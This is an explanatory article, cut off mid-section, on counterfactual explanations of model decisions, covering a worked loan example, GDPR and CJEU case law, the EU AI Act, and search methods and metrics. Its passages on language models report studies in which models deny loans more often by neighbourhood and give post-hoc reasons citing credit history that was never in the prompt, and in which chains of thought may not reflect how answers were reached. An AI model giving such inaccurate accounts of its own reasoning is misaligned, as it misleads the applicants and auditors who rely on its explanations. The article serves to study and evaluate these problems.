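# Counterfactual explanations for hypothetical inputs and their evaluation before deployment

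## Models, inputs and explanations of decisions not yet made

A counterfactual explanation states that a model's output would have been different had its input differed in a named way. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a rejected loan applicant learns that her income of £30,000 was too low and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. The paper addresses people who already have a decision and want to understand it, contest it or do better next time. But because these statements describe the model, anyone who can run it can produce and check them before it is used to make decisions about anyone. A bank's developers or an auditor can enter invented applicants, or applicants from old files, and see which changes alter the output. People do this with classifiers, which are statistical models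 that sort rows of a table into classes such as "approve" and "refuse", and more recently with large language models, which generate the text in chatbots.

### A loan model with two inputs

In this setting, a model is a fixed function from inputs to answers, so the same input always gets the same answer. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the assumptions behind counterfactual explanation, along with the ability to score any input. Retraining a model produces a new function. If a bank refits its model on this year's loans, last year's explanations may be false for the new model.

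The following model is simple enough to check by hand. It takes an applicant's income and debt, both in thousands, and computes

score = 0.04 × income − 0.06 × debt

The model approves the loan if the score is 1.0 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7, so it rejects the application.

Applicants who score exactly 1.0 lie on a straight line, income = 25 + 1.5 × debt. This line is the decision boundary, where the model's decision changes. Someone with no debt needs an income of 25 thousand, and each thousand of debt raises the requirement by 1.5 thousand. A credit model in real use may have far more features and a boundary that nobody can write down, so people search for it with test inputs.

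### Invented, past and edited inputs

The applicant with income 40 and debt 15 is a hypothetical input, an invented case given to a model to see what it would decide. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applicants for language models to judge. The two applicants in each pair have the same income, credit score and other risk-relevant features, but one has a name associated with Black people and the other has a name associated with White people.

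A historical input is a real past case that a person or an earlier model has already decided. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses US mortgage applications that lenders had denied. Invented applicants can fill gaps in the files, but their features may combine in ways that no real person's do. Records of past applicants may omit things that mattered to the original decision. The public mortgage data, for example, contain no credit scores.

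Either kind can be the starting point for a counterfactual input, which is an edited or neighbouring version of a given input that differs from it in known ways. Agarwal and colleagues built 8,373 pairs, each consisting of an application as the lender had recorded it and a copy with the neighbourhood fields swapped for those of a mostly White census tract in the same metropolitan area. They gave both versions to four small open language models. Llama-3.1-8B showed the widest gap in denial rates, denying 54.7% of the applications from mostly Hispanic tracts in New York and 34.0% of the same applications after the swap.

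The applicants' finances were identical in both versions, so the gap must come from the neighbourhood fields. The swap changed both of these, the tract's minority share and its income relative to the metropolitan area, but the researchers matched tracts closely on relative income, so the minority share is the likelier cause. The size of the gap is harder to generalise to a real lender. The prompt contained no credit score, so the models had little other information, and Agarwal and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the effect.

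### What the model would decide, why, and what would happen next

Someone looking at the refused applicant's case might want to know what the model would decide, why it would decide that, or what would happen in the world afterwards. These questions are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

Running the model settles what it would decide. It refuses, at 0.7, and it makes no difference that the applicant does not exist.

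"Why" here means which changes to the input would alter the decision, and testing edited inputs helps to find them. Raising the income to 47.5 with the debt unchanged gives a score of 1.9 − 0.9 = 1.0, an approval. Cutting the debt to 10 instead also gives 1.0. An income of 45 gives only 0.9, so a single run of the model is enough to show that "you would have got the loan with an income of 45" is false. But many explanations are true, since an income of 43 with a debt of 12 also reaches 1.0, as does every other point on the boundary. Choosing among them requires a measure of which change is smallest and a judgment about what the applicant could actually do. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different explanations may be more helpful than the single closest one. With two features, the formula is enough to work out every change that would alter the decision, but with hundreds, a handful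 of edits shows where the boundary lies near one applicant and not much about the rest of it.

Neither exercise settles what would happen afterwards. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show why with a model much like the one above. It grants a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. If only the salary is edited, it has to rise to $100,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the two changes together reach the threshold. Editing the salary while holding savings fixed is therefore a good way to test the model, but it poorly predicts what a raise would do. In the running example, someone who earns more might also pay down debt, and would then need less than 47.5.

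A change in input can also flip a model's answer without changing what the model is supposed to predict. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) calls a flipped answer "acceptance" and a change in the underlying facts "improvement". In the paper's example, a model judges from symptoms whether a hospital visitor has Covid. Cough drops may change the model's answer, but they don't cure the infection. Similarly, borrowing from a cousin to pay the bank would take a debt off the books and could change the loan model's answer, but the borrower would still owe the money.

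Old files are of limited help with this. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that lenders build and evaluate credit models on the applicants they accepted, because only those applicants have a repayment record. For a real applicant whom the bank refused, the file contains the decision but not whether that person would have repaid.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

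Part of the confusion arises because two research fields use the word "counterfactual" differently. Shmueli and colleagues define a counterfactual as an IF-THEN statement whose IF part is untrue or did not happen. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies, researchers choose the IF in advance (the patient had not taken the drug) and try to estimate the THEN. They usually use "counterfactual" to mean an outcome that did not occur. In explainability research, which tries to make models' answers understandable to people, the THEN is given (an approval from the model) and researchers look for an IF that produces it, so "counterfactual" means a changed input.

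In the loan case, "Had your income been 47.5, the model would have approved you" is a counterfactual in the sense used in explainability, while "Had the bank lent you the money, you would have repaid it" is one in the sense used in causal inference.

Counterfactual claims about the world and about a model also differ in how people can check them. A patient either took the drug or did not, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient at the same time. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986, and researchers mostly get round it by comparing averages over groups. The problem does not arise with a model, because researchers can run it on the same applicant with an income of 40 and again with an income of 47.5, and observe both outputs.

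A counterfactual explanation describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues say that their explanations describe what a model "believes", which need not match reality, and that one can state them without knowing anything about causes. They mention someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. If a lender's model favoured Capricorns in the same way, it would yield a true counterfactual explanation, "you would have got the loan had you been born in early January", that gave no information about who repays.

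The term "counterfactual" is newer in explainability than in philosophy or statistics. Shmueli and colleagues trace the general idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 analysed counterfactual statements by asking what holds in the closest possible world where the "if" part is true. A year later, the statistician Donald Rubin based a theory of causal effects on unrealised outcomes. Counterfactual explanations of a model's answers followed in 2014, when David Martens and Foster Provost asked which words would have to be missing from a web page for a classifier to stop labelling it as adult content. Wachter and colleagues later extended the method to tabular data.

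### How language models differ

A language model reads text, so each row of a table has to be turned into a description. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this with templates in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turning a medical record into a sentence about, for example, a male patient between 40 and 50 years old with normal cholesterol. They first sorted the numbers into bands, so changing a patient's age from 42 to 48 leaves the text the same and cannot test whether age matters. Free text also has wording and order, which a table does not, and an edit can change these by accident.

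A language model can also give different answers to the same input. It produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of one) and normally picks among them at random. Answers can vary even when the "temperature" is set to 0, which makes the model always take the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports that a thousand runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the machine adds up numbers. This changes the rounding, which can decide between two nearly tied tokens. After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all thousand texts were identical.

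One run of a language model on an ordinary server does not quite establish what it would decide. It is safer to run the prompt many times and report how often each answer comes up. Agarwal and colleagues ran each prompt at temperature 0 and treated the outputs as deterministic. That was probably close enough for their two-line replies, since the thousand texts in the Thinking Machines test agreed for the first 102 tokens. I would expect trouble with borderline applicants, for whom the decision could change between runs.

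A language model can also explain its own answer in words. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, divide these self-explanations into chains of thought, which the model writes before its answer, and post-hoc explanations, which it writes afterwards. They expected chains of thought to reveal more about how the model decides, since the answer could depend on them, but chains of thought did not do substantially better in their tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

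One possible reason is that the text before an answer may not have produced it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded the internal activity of five small models just before the reasoning began, and trained a simple classifier to predict the final answer from it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms. It scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most, so the models' answers seem to have depended more on the written reasoning in that task.

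*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between a chain of thought that the model needs and one that constrains what comes next. The results of Cox and colleagues show that a chain of thought can constrain a model's answers even when the model doesn't need it. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Yet on the anachronisms task, replacing the model's own reasoning with wrong reasoning flipped more than half of the answers for every model.

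Reasons given after a decision can be more plainly wrong. Agarwal and colleagues asked models for a decision and then for reasons from a standard list. Among applications from mostly Black tracts in Georgia that Llama-Open-Finance-8B denied in both the original and edited versions, it cited credit history for 52.6% of the originals and 45.9% of the edited copies. Neither version of the prompt contained any credit history, so a reasonable objection to the missing record cannot explain the difference.

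### Three levels of evaluation

How much testing an explanation needs depends on the claims made for it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three levels of evaluation that people still use.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses only computation. For the loan model, it could mean running the model on the input with income 47.5 to confirm the approval, or counting how many features an explanation changes. It costs little, but it relies on a proxy for quality that someone should already have tested on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it suits immature methods, or cases where experimenting on people would be unethical.

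Human-grounded evaluation asks people to do a simplified task. Lay volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, or read why the model refused one applicant and predict its answer for another. An explanation's simulatability is how well it supports such predictions. Volunteers might also say what would have to change for the model to approve. A language model can replace the volunteers, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports experiments with both people and language models. If only a language model makes the predictions, the test is again purely computational, unless someone has checked that it predicts as people do.

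In application-grounded evaluation, the people who will use the explanations perform the real task. For example, loan officers would review real applications with and without explanations, and the researcher would measure whether the explanations improved their decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person helps.

Human studies of any kind are rare in explainability research. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found a human study in 128 of them (0.7%). Their keyword search will have missed some, but even ten times as many would be only 7% of the papers.

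The shortage matters because success at one level may not carry over to the next. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that few people's jobs consist of predicting a model's output. In an experiment they cite, how well an explanation helped people predict the output did not indicate how well it helped them with a real task. Explanations can still be tested on the real task before deployment. For their own study, they recruited professional fraud analysts to review an online retailer's past transactions, which the analysts had not seen before.

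## Whether a particular decision can be explained before it is made

The bank in the running example can work out that its model would refuse an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, and that an income of 47.5 would change the answer, before any such person applies. Yet Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argue in an influential 2017 legal paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, that nobody can explain a particular decision in advance. They were asking whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, would entitle people to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Wachter and Mittelstadt also wrote the paper with the £45,000 loan example that year, with Russell.

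### The argument that reasons come only after the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguish explanations of a system, which describe how it works in general (for example, which criteria it uses), from explanations of a specific decision, which give the reasons for one outcome. They also distinguish ex ante explanations, given before an automated decision, from ex post explanations, given after it. Before scoring an applicant, a lender can describe the types of data it uses, the purpose of the score and its possible effect on the interest rate. Afterwards, the lender can also tell the applicant her score, which of her data went into it and how much weight each item had.

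Their argument has three premises:

1. To explain a specific decision is to give the rationale for it.
2. Nobody can know the rationale for a decision before the decision is made.
3. An ex ante explanation comes before the decision.

It follows that an ex ante explanation can address only how the system works.

They then apply this to the GDPR. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Companies must give this information when they collect the data, before any decision, so it can concern only the system. They read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words, even though it lets people ask for information after a decision. The GDPR mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. They conclude that people have a limited "right to be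 informed" about how a system works, but no right to an explanation of their own case.

The second premise is the weak one, and the paper allows an exception to it. If a model is simple or linear and its owner discloses it fully, people can in principle predict the rationale for a specific decision. The loan model in the running example is linear, so it falls within this exception and does not refute the paper. But if people can know the reasons for a linear model's decision in advance, the second premise is not logically necessary. The obstacle with other models must be their complexity or secrecy, and neither has much to do with timing.

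### The reply from Selbst and Powles

Selbst and Powles replied in the same journal later in 2017, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They point out that a trained model is generally a fixed function, with no special rules for individual cases. A complete explanation of the system, together with the applicant's data, is therefore enough to determine what the decision will be, whether or not the model is linear.

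They also distinguish processing a person's data from making a decision about her. A bank can run an application through its model and see the result before it issues a decision. An applicant could even run the model herself, since she has her own data or can request it. But she would probably need the whole model, and the bank might object that it is a trade secret.

Whether a decision can be explained before it is made depends largely on what counts as a "complete" explanation. An applicant would learn little about her own case from a list of the features in the loan model. A summary of how much each feature matters on average might explain a lot to a typical applicant but nothing to an unusual one. Selbst and Powles discuss both kinds of partial explanation and argue that the law requires more. They consider information "meaningful" if it lets a person exercise her rights, for example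 by contesting the decision or working out whether she has a discrimination claim. This is an interpretation of the GDPR, and a lawyer could reject it while accepting everything they say about fixed models.

Running a complex model in advance shows what it would decide but not why, and nobody can work out the reasons by reading the millions of numbers inside it. Waiting until after the decision does not help, because a bank, for example, has the same model and the same data the day after as the day before. Counterfactual explanations solve part of the problem, since testing each one takes only one more run of the model.

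Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, is more pessimistic, arguing that a right to explanation is feasible only for models whose steps a person can trace, such as a decision tree. For complex models, people rely on methods such as LIME and Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output, and he points out that these only approximate the model's reasoning. His objection has less force against counterfactual explanations, which need no such approximation. However, each counterfactual covers only a single change, so a bank could give an applicant two true ones and leave out a third that she would have found more useful.

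Models with random outputs are a harder case. Selbst and Powles wrote in 2017 that the random draw has no explanation, before or after it happens. They knew of no machine learning system that worked this way but allowed that one might appear, and language models are now an example. A bank that used a language model could still report in advance how often the model would refuse a given applicant and how a higher income would change that rate. The bank would learn the outcome of a particular run only afterward, and would learn nothing more about the reasons from it.

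### What an advance explanation leaves out

The bank's explanation of its decision on the invented applicant, who has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, may be wrong for a real applicant who later reports the same figures.

One reason is that the real applicant's data may differ from the invented applicant's. Somebody typed in a debt of 15 for the invented applicant, but a credit agency's file on the real one might show 18. If the bank uses that figure, the model gives her a score of 1.6 − 1.08 = 0.52. An income of 47.5 would raise her score only to 0.82, which is still a refusal, and she would need an income of 52 to be approved. The model would give the same results even if the agency's figure were wrong.

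Human discretion also limits what can be explained in advance. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.7 might approve the loan anyway because the applicant has just found a better job. Running the model can't predict this, so the advance explanation covers only the model's recommendation. Under the guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, a decision is not "solely" automated if a person reviews the output and takes other factors into account. If staff routinely apply the output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated, and explaining the model's output comes close to explaining the decision.

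The bank may also refit the model before the real applicant applies, which would move the decision boundary.

An honest explanation given before the decision must therefore state its conditions. If the bank's data are as stated, the model stays the same and nobody overrules it, the answer will be a refusal, and an income of 47.5 would change that answer. When a fixed model decides alone, the bank learns only whether those conditions held by waiting for the decision.

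### What EU law requires

In the same guidelines, adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018, the authorities recommend something close to a hypothetical input. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about the "envisaged consequences" of automated processing, and the authorities want companies to illustrate these with real, tangible examples. They describe an insurer that sets premiums by monitoring how its customers drive and offers them an app that compares fictional drivers, including one who accelerates fast and brakes at the last minute. The app also gives tips on driving better and paying less. The authorities add that companies can use similar techniques to explain past decisions.

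The example is a loose counterfactual test. If the dangerous driver has both bad habits and the careful driver has neither, customers cannot tell which habit raises the premium. They could if the app changed one habit at a time.

The guidelines are closer to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's position on the disputed right. The authorities read Article 15 as covering the envisaged consequences of processing, not an explanation of a particular decision. They expect companies to give general information, such as the factors in a decision and their weight "on an aggregate level".

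The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, named only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her information, including a score, that showed her credit standing to be very good. The Vienna court hearing the case saw clear indications that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

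An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should get, among other things, the formula, the value she was given for each factor and the ranges of data that would have given the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU did not adopt this list, but held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of both the mechanism and the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. However, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data "would have led to a different result".

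That is a counterfactual explanation, such as "your income would have had to be 47.5". But the CJEU only permitted the Vienna court to accept such an explanation in a case of this kind. It did not require companies to give one, and it set no rule on how many changes they should report. Whatever form of explanation they choose, companies must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a bank that gave an applicant a false counterfactual would not meet this requirement.

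Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company that objects on this ground must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. It also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The judgment largely supports Selbst and Powles on decisions already made. It does not establish that people can demand the same explanation before they apply, although the CJEU treats the right of access in Article 15 as part of a whole with the earlier duties in Articles 13 and 14. An invented applicant has no rights under the GDPR, so a bank that tests its model on one does so for its own purposes or to prepare for the explanations that real applicants will request.

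Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. As worded in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, with one category excepted. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right can apply when a loan officer uses a score and then exercises judgment. But the article applies to a "decision taken", so it gives no right to an explanation before the decision is made.

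As of December 2026, Article 86 of the AI Act formally applies but may have little effect. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. For the systems in Annex III, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, those duties now start on 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, so its own date has not moved.

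Almost all of Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, has been postponed. Arguably, no system is legally "high-risk" until December 2027, so Article 86 would not apply to anything before then. It could also be argued that the list in Annex III already identifies the systems well enough for Article 86 to apply. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps its existing credit model could therefore remain outside Article 86 for longer.

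The first court questions about Article 86 came before it applied. In November 2024, a court in Sofia referred a dispute between Yettel Bulgaria and a consumer to the CJEU (Official Journal of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)*, 2025). The questions include whether a consumer can demand the algorithm itself and whether a court can order the company to produce its source code, according to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). In May 2026, Smith wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that this case and a second one were still undecided, and that neither could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86.

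## Finding the smallest change that flips a decision

Many changes to an input would flip the decision, and an explanation of the kind the CJEU accepted has to give one of them. Most methods report the smallest change, so they need a definition of "small" and a way to search for that change.

### The loss function

In Wachter and colleagues' definition, the variables that the explanation names should ideally change as little as possible, and all other variables stay constant.

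To find the new values, they reverse the way people train a model. In training, an optimiser holds the example inputs fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the right answers. Here the optimiser holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x is the original input, x′ is the candidate, f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate and y′ is the desired score. The squared term penalizes missing the desired score, and d is the distance between the candidate and the original. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the distance. When λ is small, leaving the input unchanged gives the lowest total, and as λ grows, the penalty for missing the desired score comes to outweigh the distance needed to reach it.

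For the loan applicant, x is (40, 15), y′ is 1.0 and her score of 0.7 leaves a gap of 0.3. Suppose that d divides any change in income by 15 and any change in debt by 5, then adds the two. The search goes as follows:

1. Set λ to 1. The penalty for the whole gap is only 0.3² = 0.09, less than the cost of closing it, so the optimiser leaves the applicant where she is.
2. Raise λ to 10. The optimiser works out how the total would respond to a slight change in each feature and takes small steps downhill. At first it raises income and cuts debt together. Once the gap is below about 0.17, cutting debt costs more than it saves, so later steps return debt to 15. The search settles at an income of 45.4 and a score of 0.92.
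3. Raise λ to 100 and then to 1,000. Income moves to 47.3 and then to 47.48.
4. Run the model on the result. An income of 47.48 scores 0.9992, which is still a refusal.

The search approaches the boundary from the wrong side but never reaches it. Setting the target slightly too high solves this; with a target of 1.01 and λ at 100, the search stops at 47.54, which the model approves. Wachter and colleagues raise λ until the solution is "sufficiently close", so anyone using their method should run the model on the final input before calling it a counterfactual.

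The optimiser has only one minimum to find with a linear model, but there can be many with a neural network, and a downhill search may stop at one that is not the lowest. Wachter and colleagues therefore start several searches from random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### How the distance measure changes the answer

Raising the applicant's income by 7.5 flips the decision, and so does cutting her debt by 5. In raw units the debt change is smaller. But incomes vary more than debts, so a change of 5 may be ordinary for income and large for debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical applicant lies from the median. If the deviation is 15 for income and 5 for debt, the income change becomes the smaller one, at 7.5 / 15 = 0.5 compared with 5 / 5 = 1.0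 for debt.

Which change counts as smallest also depends on how the individual changes are combined. One can add up their sizes or take the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Distance measure | Closest approved input | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw changes | income 40, debt 10 | 5 |
| Sum of scaled changes | income 47.5, debt 15 | 0.5 |
| Straight line, raw | income 42.3, debt 11.5 | 4.2 |
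| Straight line, scaled | income 46, debt 14 | 0.45 |

All four counterfactuals are true of the model, and each is the smallest change under its own measure. Minimising straight-line distance tends to produce small changes to several features, while minimising the sum of scaled changes tends to change only one. Wachter and colleagues prefer the sum because people find an explanation with few changes easier to follow.

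A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction, they searched for changes that would make the prediction average. With raw squared distances, the search returned a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span only a few points, so a fall of 5.3 counted as a small change. With the sum of scaled changes, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

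The same experiment also showed that the network's predictions for both Black students in the sample depended on race, a more useful finding for an audit. Their closest counterfactuals included changing their race to White. The counterfactuals for the White students left race unchanged, but this does not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a minimal counterfactual does not identify every factor that matters.

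### Criteria for a good counterfactual

Closeness is only one of the criteria researchers now use. The most basic is validity, which means that the model gives the other answer when run on the changed input. *FlowCF* (2026), which presents a search method for tabular data, measures validity as the share of inputs for which the method's counterfactual flips the answer. According to a catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, some researchers instead treat validity as a matter of degree, measured for example by the model's confidence in the new answer.

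Proximity is the distance between a counterfactual and the original input. A valid counterfactual is minimal if no other valid one is closer. Minimality is harder to establish than proximity because it requires knowing the smallest possible distance. Researchers who can compute that distance report the distance to a method's counterfactual as a multiple of the smallest. Sparsity is the number or share of features that change, and fewer changes are better.

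Plausibility is how closely the changed input resembles real ones. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) measure it in *counterfactuals* by the distance to the nearest cases in the training data. A change is actionable if it leaves alone anything the person cannot alter, such as country of birth, and gives other features only values the person could achieve. People usually impose this as a rule during the search. Diversity is how much the counterfactuals in a set differ from one another, and a common measure is the average distance between pairs.

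These criteria can conflict, as two rows of the table above show. Under scaled straight-line distance, income 46 with debt 14 is closer than income 47.5 alone (0.45 against 0.5), but it changes two features instead of one. Someone who wants both proximity and sparsity has to decide how much extra distance to accept in order to change fewer features.

Minimality also conflicts with plausibility, sometimes badly. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) computed minimal counterfactuals for random forests, which are models that combine the votes of many decision trees. They then used an outlier detector to check whether the changed inputs were realistic. On census data, 96% passed, but on measurements of wheat seeds only 18% did. When they made plausibility a condition of the search, every counterfactual passed. This condition can require larger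 changes, because the closest counterfactual may not be realistic. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) reports that plausibility often reduces diversity as well, especially where features are strongly related and few combinations of changes are realistic.

Proximity scores mean little without the validity rate, because a search that fails to flip the decision can still score well on proximity. In *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), a popular method called DiCE scored 0.917 for proximity, where higher is better, and beat the paper's own method at 0.900. But only a third of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid. The others had barely moved from the original input and did not flip the decision. *FlowCF* avoids this problem by averaging distances over valid counterfactuals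 only, but this introduces a different bias because it drops the cases a method could not solve, which are probably the hard ones.

It is also unclear how much these scores matter to people. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, then compared the ratings with seven automatic measures. Six measures had almost no correlation with people's ratings of overall quality (below 0.1 in absolute value), and the seventh had a correlation of 0.31. Some correlations were negative for mushrooms and positive for obesity. With at most 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so it may have missed moderate ones. Participants also rated the explanations without having to use them.

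### Four ways to search

Gradient search, the method of Wachter and colleagues, needs a model whose score changes smoothly with the input. This makes it suitable for neural networks but not for random forests, whose decision trees split on thresholds such as "income above 45". A small rise in income usually leaves the score unchanged, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow.

DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, searches for several counterfactuals at once and favors ones that differ from each other. For the loan applicant, it might return one with an income of 48, one with a debt of 9, and one with an income of 44 and a debt of 12. Some versions use gradients, and others only sample inputs and run the model on them.

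A third approach searches real cases, without optimisation, for the nearest one that gets the other answer. That answer must come from the model under study, so a bank using old loan files must first run the new model on them. Suppose the nearest approved case has an income of 55 and a debt of 12. It is realistic because it is a real case, but it changes both features and lies at a scaled distance of 1.6, more than three times the minimum. A refinement called NICE copies features from the real case one at a time until the answer flips. Here it could stop after copying the income, since an income of 55 with a debt of 15 scores 1.3. The result changes only one feature and is closer, at a distance of 1.0, but this is still twice the minimum.

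Exact search uses the model's internal structure. For a random forest, an integer program assigns each leaf (an end point of a tree) a variable that is 1 if the changed input lands there and 0 otherwise. Constraints require the input to land in exactly one leaf per tree, its features to be consistent with those leaves, and the trees' combined vote to give the desired decision. The solver then minimises the distance between the original and changed inputs. It discards a region of inputs once it can show that the region contains nothing closer than the best candidate so far. When no regions are left, that candidate is provably minimal.

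Exact search can also prove that no counterfactual exists. An applicant with an income of 20 cannot get the loan by cutting debt, because even with no debt she scores 0.8. A gradient search would fail to find an answer, and the bank would not know whether none existed or the search had missed it.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | A model with a smooth score, and access to its gradients | Neither validity nor minimality |
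| DiCE | In its sampling versions, only the ability to run the model | Neither validity nor minimality |
| Nearest real case | A file of cases and the model's answer to each | A valid, realistic input, if the file has one with the other answer |
| Exact search | The model's full structure, and computing time | A valid and minimal counterfactual, if the solver finishes |

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, using the same models and measures, and no method was best on every measure. Wachter and colleagues' method was the fastest, at under a second, and its counterfactuals were close to the originals but sometimes unlike real data. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features. A method based on real cases gave the most realistic counterfactuals, but they were further from the originals. The benchmark did not include integer programming.

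Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, fill that gap for random forests. They took forests of 100 trees on five datasets and asked each method for 1,000 counterfactuals per forest. A sampling version of DiCE failed in 1% to 16.6% of cases, depending on the dataset. When it succeeded, its answers were on average 1.0 to 4.8 times as far away as necessary. In the loan example, a factor of 4.8 would mean telling the applicant that an income of 76 would get her approved, when 47.5 would be enough. This would be true but would badly mislead her about how close she was. The comparison is a little unfair to DiCE, which aims for variety and cannot use the structure of the trees.

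Exact methods were fairly fast. Integer programming took between 0.6 and 43 seconds per counterfactual and was faster than DiCE on three of the five datasets. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal's own exact method first builds a map of the forest's decision regions, which took up to nine minutes, and then answers each query in milliseconds. A website that gives applicants instant answers needs that speed, but a bank testing its model on invented applicants doesn't. Even at 43 seconds each, the bank could get 1,000 minimal counterfactuals in about 12 hours. For tree models of this size, there is little reason to use an approximate method before deployment.

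*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the search for the smallest change as straightforward for linear models but computationally hard for deep neural networks and large tree ensembles. Exact formulations exist for neural networks, as *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) notes, but a language model with billions of weights is far too large for them. People who test language models usually choose the edits themselves or ask the model to write its own counterfactual.

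### The assumptions behind the smallest change

A provably minimal counterfactual can still be bad advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions people make when they treat these explanations as useful to the person affected.

One assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to a real-world action and doesn't affect the other features. Their example is a credit model that uses income and length of employment. An applicant told she needs a higher income might find a better-paid job, but this resets her length of employment to zero, so she may be refused again. If she waits for a raise at her current job instead, both features improve, and she needs a smaller raise than the explanation stated.

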